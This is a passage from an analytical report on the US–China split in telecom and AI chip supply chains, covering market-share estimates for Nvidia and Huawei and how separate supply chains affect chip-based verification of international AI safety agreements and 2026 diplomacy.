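Security policy explains only part of the 2026 change. Dell'Oro attributes it partly to the companies' different strengths in optical and routing equipment, which is selling fast because of AI data centres. But Huawei also redirected its effort towards countries that still admit it. Its share across all markets outside North America, including China, reached a record 41 percent in 2025, according to Signal Integrity Journal. Dell'Oro credited Huawei's product range, research spending and concentration on places where it could still compete.

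Ericsson and Nokia won orders in the countries that excluded Huawei, but lost business in China as a result. Uitto put their combined share of the Chinese market at 3 percent. Ericsson's Chinese revenue fell from 10.2 billion kronor in 2024 to about 7 billion in 2025. Nokia's revenue in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, fell from almost €2.2 billion in 2019 to €913 million in 2025.

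The chip controls hurt Huawei much more than the network bans did. Its revenue fell by about 30 percent in 2021, mostly because it could no longer get processors for its phones and had sold the Honor brand.

#### AI chips

Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In October 2025 he told an investor event that its share had fallen to zero. Research firms' estimates are less dramatic and differ from one another. The ABC News article, by the Associated Press, reports estimates by the brokerage Bernstein. The adviser Hutong Research gave its figure to Kok and colleagues, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the market researcher IDC's count for early 2026.

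| Period | Who estimated it | Nvidia's share in China | Huawei's share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | Huang | About 95% | Not given |
| 2025 | Hutong Research | 55% | Not given |
| 2025 | Bernstein | About 40% | About 40% |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | 34% | 28% |
| 2026, forecast | Bernstein | About 8% | About 50% |

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with disclosures from American officials and Nvidia that H200 exports were still minimal in mid-July and that licensed H20 sales totalled about $60 million. Most of the 678,000 must therefore have been weaker cards that need no licence, or chips that arrived without a required one. IDC did not break down the number or state whether it included the B200 and B300, two Blackwell models that Washington does not clear for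 China, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huang's "zero" is best understood as referring to Nvidia's licensed business, which he was lobbying to regain.

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the same six months, up from a little over 300,000. This increase replaced at most about half of the shipments Nvidia lost, and other Chinese companies filled some of the rest. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Huawei would have to ship about 60 percent more chips in the second half of the year than in the first to reach the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects for the whole year.

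Whether it can do so depends on factories. SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues, and buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the newest chips. No Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships memory under its own name but has not named its source. Chinese makers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent within two months as memory grew more expensive, the Russian technology site CNews reported in September 2026. That month Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

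Chip counts also don't show what the chips are used for. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese products had passed half of the home market but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of much greater separation. That forecast could come true either because Chinese factories produce enough chips or because Nvidia chips stop arriving and the market shrinks.

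Hutong estimates that overseas data centres provide roughly 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Before BIS restricted this rented capacity, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected it to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Within days of the rule, Tencent and Alibaba warned investors that they might have to delay models or scale back plans. Young AI companies such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may suffer more, because they own few data centres and would have to rent from their larger competitors.

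### Why the AI chip market splits differently

In telecom, only the importing countries blocked the trade. China never stopped Huawei from selling to Britain, and it threatened countries that refused to buy, so an importer could have restored the trade by changing its mind. In AI chips, both the exporter and the importer block sales, so the trade needs both governments' consent. In 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, but Beijing did not let most of the chips in. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA expects no China data center revenue even after H200 export approval* reports that Nvidia's finance chief told analysts she did not know whether China would allow the imports. American licences are therefore worth less as a concession than Washington may have assumed, and each new American restriction gives Beijing another reason to refuse. Micron's case is closer to telecom than to Nvidia's, because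 the United States was content for Micron to sell.

A mobile network needs its vendor's continuing access for updates and repairs, whereas a data centre can train models on chips with no outside connection. The risk of remote shutdown is therefore easier to manage for chips than for base stations, at least in data centres built for training. Data centres that serve the public need a connection, but their owners can still isolate the chips' management systems from it.

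Isolating equipment does not protect buyers from an embargo, and chip buyers are more exposed to one than telecom operators are. An operator can use the same base station for about a decade, while an AI developer who wants to stay near the frontier has to buy more and faster chips every year or two. A supplier's government can therefore do a great deal of damage by stopping the next delivery.

The last difference is what buyers can use instead. Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung took 96 percent of worldwide radio network revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group* (2026). A Western country that excludes the two Chinese companies still has three established suppliers, and if China excludes the Europeans, it still has Huawei, the largest of the five. Either side pays more or loses some competition, but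 its phones still work. The choice is narrowing, though, as TelecomLead's *Global RAN Market Stabilizes in 2025* reports that market concentration reached a ten-year high in 2025.

China has no comparable substitute for Nvidia. Huawei's chips provide only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia's do, and the company cannot meet demand at home. Excluding Nvidia therefore slows Chinese AI developers in a way that excluding Huawei never slowed British phone users. Beijing has accepted that slowdown, which is evidence that it takes dependence on American chips seriously, whether as a security problem or an industrial one.

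Software also makes the split in chips harder to undo. Phones and networks follow common international standards, so a phone works with an Ericsson mast or a Huawei one, and an operator can change suppliers by buying new equipment. AI developers, however, tune their programs to a particular maker's chips. Most have used Nvidia's CUDA software, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN. A Chinese company that has spent two years rewriting its training code for Huawei's Ascend processors has much less reason to return to Nvidia, even if both governments reverse their policies. Telecom may be moving in the same direction. IEEE ComSoc warns that exclusion from China could add to the risk of separate Western and Chinese versions of 6G, the mobile standard due around 2030.

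## What two separate chip supply chains mean for AI safety agreements

The split in the AI chip market also matters for international agreements on AI. Since about 2023, researchers have been working out how governments could check each other's compliance with such agreements, which might cap the size of training runs or require testing of powerful models before release. Most of their designs involve counting, locating or monitoring chips, and many assume that nearly all advanced AI chips will keep coming from the same few companies.

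### Why the proposals rely on chips

Compute is easier for governments to control than algorithms, training data or finished models, which are files that anyone can copy and hide. Ansari points out that large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power, that governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and that regulators can count the operations a chip performs. Chips could also, in principle, log the computations they run.

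Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have one to three. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates their packaging, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies produce high-bandwidth memory.

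Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. To control new chips, they propose that inspectors follow each one from the factory through packaging to a monitored data centre, and that production stop at any factory inspectors cannot track. They consider this technically sufficient today, but deliberately set aside political objections. Those objections would be considerable in 2026, because SMIC would have to admit foreign monitors or stop making Huawei's processors.

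### What an agreement would have to check

The fullest account of how such checks could fit together comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things about a country:

1. It did the AI work that it declared.
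2. That work followed the rules, for example because a model passed the required tests.
3. Its known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A country that wants to cheat will target whichever check is easiest to beat, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four points on its own.

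| Layer | How it works | Must inspectors trust the other country's AI chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the work it did | Yes | Existing features are probably breakable |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | No, but both countries must trust the taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
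| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | No, but inspectors must know what the chips can do | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations to inspectors | No | Depends on how loyal the people involved are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | No | Some people lie well |
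| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | No | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers could start soonest because governments already use all of them. Large AI projects also involve many people who might talk. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Those numbers may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the first three layers until substantial further research is done.

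### How the designs fare with two supply chains

#### Reports from the chip itself

On-chip reporting depends most on who made the chip. It starts with secure boot, which makes a chip run only approved system software. That software logs which code and data produced a model and signs the log with a secret key. Inspectors could then check the log without seeing the model.

The method works only if the inspecting country trusts the chip's designer and factory. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among the main obstacles, especially for checks between the United States and China. They also doubt the security features now on the market, since individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar ones from leading companies. Designers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost roughly $120 billion.

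Location checks have the same problem, because American inspectors would have to trust Huawei not to copy the secret keys in its own processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions adding a second processor beside an existing chip to report its location. This processor could come from a supplier that both countries accept, whatever the brand of the AI chip.

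#### Monitoring from outside

A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should have produced. The brand of the AI chip matters much less with this method, but the tap becomes the security risk because it could hide a function for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design for the tap. The country under inspection could scan every device, take some apart, watch the manufacturing and limit what the devices send out.

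The fastest links between AI chips are harder to tap because they are proprietary, and some are built into the same package as the chip. Engineers would have to redesign that hardware to get at the data, and with two supply chains they would have to do this separately for Nvidia's links and Huawei's.

Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that would work with any brand of chip. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers to users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. But Ansari cites research showing that large-scale training can now be spread out using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which may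 eventually make this method ineffective.

Power meters also work with any brand of chip, but inspectors can interpret the readings only if they know how much work the chip does for each unit of electricity. A country that understated the speed of its own chip could use the unreported capacity for secret work. American inspectors can buy an Nvidia chip and test it thoroughly. To test an Ascend, they would need samples from Huawei or the open market, and would have to confirm that these matched the chips in the data centre.

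#### Recomputing declared work

Another way to check a declaration is to repeat part of the work:

1. The developer saves snapshots of its model during training, with the code and data used between them.
2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random.
3. They rerun those stretches on a separate cluster that both countries protect. The inspecting country supplies and operates the machines, while the other country guards the room and controls what information leaves it.
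4. If each rerun ends close to the next snapshot, the declaration is probably true.

Scher and Thiergart call the need for computers that both countries trust "a tall order", and a second supply chain makes it harder to meet. An American team that wanted to repeat training done on Ascend processors would need some of those processors, and might suspect that Huawei had rigged them to produce the results it wanted. The Chinese developer could instead convert its code to run on American chips. Inspectors could also simulate an Ascend in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would be about 10,000 times slower.

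Different chips also round numbers differently, so rerunning a computation on another brand will not give exactly the same result. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a wide margin makes it easier for a false declaration to pass.

#### Inspections and registries

Inspectors can count Ascend servers as easily as Nvidia ones. They can also examine serial numbers and check that the machines work, which matters because the New York smuggling case involved a warehouse of dummy servers. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors need a reliable record of what should be in the building. They also need an address to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing earlier research, say satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones increasingly look like ordinary buildings.

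Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centres. A registry would give each chip a unique number and record every owner until the chip is destroyed. It could cover chips from American, Chinese or any other designers, but it would need honest production records from every factory.

### What a registry of US-designed chips would miss

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agreement relies on a registry of US-designed chips, and American companies report every sale to it. One unit of compute is the processing power of one standard chip. A country begins with 900,000 units of registered American chips and 100,000 units of domestic chips that the registry does not cover. Each year it imports another 100,000 registered units, and its stock of domestic compute doubles. Nobody smuggles chips, and no chips wear out.

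If R is the registered compute and D is the domestic compute, the registry misses a share of D / (R + D).

| Year | Registered units | Domestic units | Share missed | Share missed if imports stop after year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 17% | 18% |
| 2 | 1,100,000 | 400,000 | 27% | 31% |
| 3 | 1,200,000 | 800,000 | 40% | 47% |
| 4 | 1,300,000 | 1,600,000 | 55% | 64% |

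Most of the country's compute falls outside the registry within four years, even though the registry contains no errors. Continued American sales slow the decline in coverage only a little, because the growth of domestic chips has a much larger effect. This weakens the argument that selling China more Nvidia chips would keep its AI industry visible.

The percentage of chips missing from the registry can also mislead. Suppose the agreement bans any training run that occupies 100,000 units for three months. The domestic stock is large enough for one such run in year 0, when the registry misses only 10 percent, and for 16 at once in year 4. An inspector needs to know whether the unregistered chips are enough to break the rules, and they are from the start.

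Now suppose that inspectors enter the domestic factories at the beginning of year 1 and register 95 percent of the chips made there. By year 4 the factories have made 1.5 million new units, and inspectors have missed 75,000 of them. Together with the 100,000 units that existed before the inspectors arrived, the total missed is 175,000, or 6 percent. Access to the factories has closed most of the gap without changing who designs the chips. The missed units are still enough for one prohibited run, so the country would also have to declare its older chips, and inspectors would have to check that declaration.

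Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The rest, about 3.4 million, belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. Only about 15 percent of the total can be located from public sources. A complete registry would therefore take a lot of work even on the American side of the supply chain, and China's domestic chips are already too numerous to leave out.

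### Does separation harm coordination?

#### The loss of a common point of control

A single supply chain lets a government restrict and track chips without the consent of the country that uses them. Washington can stop TSMC from filling an order and require Nvidia to report its sales, even if Beijing objects. Critics of separation fear that Washington will lose this ability before any agreement exists.

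They also fear that countries would lose an incentive to join a safety agreement. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with approved regulation of advanced AI could import the best chips. That offer is worth much less to a country that makes its own. Ansari also raises a timing problem. By one estimate, leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to build governance functions into their chips, and the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. Governments could insist on those functions while chip manufacturing is concentrated, but it might not stay concentrated that long.

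The main reply is that this point of control belonged to the United States and its allies alone. They have used it against Chinese companies since 2019, so Beijing loses nothing it valued as a basis for cooperation. Access to American chips was also a weaker incentive than it looked. Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which suggests it would not accept intrusive inspections in return for more of them.

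China's own supply chain is also concentrated. SMIC makes most of Huawei's logic dies, and few companies can supply the memory or packaging. If Beijing agreed to a registry, inspectors would have a few more factories to watch. The separation is also incomplete, because Chinese factories still depend on foreign machines.

Supporters of the first position can answer that getting Beijing to agree is the difficulty. With American chips, Washington could count most of China's compute from sales records alone. With Chinese chips, it needs Beijing's permission or good spies. The United States therefore loses a real fallback, which would matter most if relations broke down and one side stopped cooperating. But that loss does much less to explain why the two countries would fail to reach an agreement in the first place.

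American export controls may reduce the number of countries that inspectors must visit while making the most important of them harder to inspect. Scher and Thiergart note that the controls make monitoring easier by concentrating compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. However, Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which controls that are too strict speed up the rival's own chip development.

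#### Each side can trust its own chips

The opposite view is that separation does little harm and might even help. Operators of Chinese data centres that run Ascend processors have no reason to fear an American kill switch, so Beijing might more readily let inspectors attach monitors to the outside of the machines. Baker and colleagues consider external devices easier to secure than functions inside AI chips. Engineers can add some of them to existing chips, and can design them from the start for security instead of speed.

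A shared supply chain would also have given the two countries very unequal assurance. American inspectors might have accepted signed records from Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres, but Chinese inspectors would have been unwise to trust records from the same American company's chips in a Virginia data centre. An agreement that both countries could trust would have needed external checks even with a shared supply chain.

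The weakness of this argument is that an owner's trust in its chips does not help an inspector. American inspectors would want to know whether a Huawei Ascend chip was doing more work than its owner declared. On-chip reporting, the most precise layer of verification, would be useless to them, and they could make only approximate estimates with external devices. The layers outside the chip are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect them to suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing, but agreements can tolerate less of it as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

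External monitors also don't help with undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals concentrate on keeping known chips within the rules and pay less attention to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. The case that the split is harmless is therefore fairly strong for known data centres but weak for unknown ones, because a separate supply chain that inspectors cannot enter makes them harder to find.

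*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, would have parties switch off chips as a last resort if inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing. This works with any brand, because an inspector who cannot read an Ascend's logs can still confirm that it is unplugged. Few governments would accept a shutdown of a commercial data centre, but the option means that distrust of the other side's hardware makes verification more burdensome without making it impossible.

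#### The allegations do the damage

The third position is that the physical split matters less than the accusations that came with it. After years of public warnings about backdoors, officials are likely to regard a monitoring device as a backdoor, even if an international body designed it.

The best evidence is the H20 summons, in which the CAC treated American proposals to track chips as grounds for suspecting a chip already on sale. A treaty would ask China to install equipment that actually reported on its chips.

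A suspicious official could find several reasons for concern in the proposals. The draft treaty includes "remote deactivation capabilities" that would let an international council disable chips when it could not verify compliance. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using American export enforcement to test methods that could later support AI agreements. This makes good engineering sense, but the tools for a joint agreement would then begin as tools for keeping chips away from China. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any arrangement that lets a few producing states disable the chips, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, works with states' consent and has no power to switch off their reactors.

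A single summons from the CAC is thin evidence of what China would accept in a treaty. The CAC seems to have objected to functions that would serve only the American government, and it has not publicly rejected a jointly designed monitor. The summons also suited China's plans for its chip industry, so the regulator may have been looking for a reason to object.

A second reply is that mutual suspicion has not stopped verification before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and each side's staff accompanied the other's inspectors. Suspicion affects which designs countries will accept, but engineers can often accommodate it. Baker and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which the inspected country's own chips would approve its work while inspectors watched the approvals. The inspectors could see everything relevant but could not veto it,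 so no one abroad would have a kill switch. Another option is to require several governments to approve any shutdown.

The Snowden documents had given Beijing reason to distrust foreign equipment before the chip allegations. The allegations have probably deepened that distrust by tying a specific technical idea to a political grievance. Researchers could reduce the damage by keeping location checks for export enforcement separate from designs for safety agreements, but they would then lose the practical trials that Avellar and Grunewald want.

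This position has the least evidence of the three, mainly because nobody has yet presented a jointly designed monitor to the two governments. It also describes the harm that officials could most easily avoid, since a government could stop making unsupported claims about backdoors immediately, while undoing the separation of the two supply chains would take years.

### US–China diplomacy in 2026

The US and Chinese governments are not yet negotiating any of this. Their first official talks on AI took place in May 2024, and more than two years passed without another round, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two countries can cooperate on safety in practical ways while they compete.

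Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. In its statement, carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry expressed hopes for better governance but did not mention chips or verification. The two sides had still signed nothing by mid-September, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

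Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced more. Before the leaders met, American officials had announced plans for a line of communication about AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) nonetheless describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The seventh item in China's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

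The White House published almost the same words, apart from the American term "Super Intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. Neither passage defines an incident or covers chips or verification. None of the eight items on the Chinese list covers chips or verification either, although one endorses the results of the two countries' trade talks.

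An incident channel does not need verification in the way a limit on training would. A government that calls to report an accident has chosen to disclose it, and the other side can compare the report with its own intelligence. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend modeling the dialogue on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea. They say such talks last when the meetings are routine, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in them. That model does not depend on whose chips either country uses.

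Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Outsiders do not know whether the guardrails would apply to models, data centres or something else. On the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The American rule on rented compute also came into force on 19 November.

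A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The written statements released after the talks contained no such agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Chip inspections could do very little to verify this promise even if it were in writing. Inspectors with a perfect registry and a monitor on every server could establish how much computing an army did, but not whether an officer had approved a strike.

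Separate supply chains have little practical effect on what the two governments have agreed so far. They would matter if the guardrails later included a cap on training runs or compulsory tests before a model's release, because inspectors would then need to know where the chips were and what they were being used for.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises the two governments to start with narrow technical risks and to hold any talks on export controls separately. Separate talks make sense for a channel to discuss AI incidents, because a dispute over Nvidia's H200 chip could otherwise end conversations about accidents. The separation would be hard to maintain for a cap on training, because American negotiators would want to count the chips in China, and Chinese negotiators would ask why they should help while Washington was using such counts to decide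 what China may buy.
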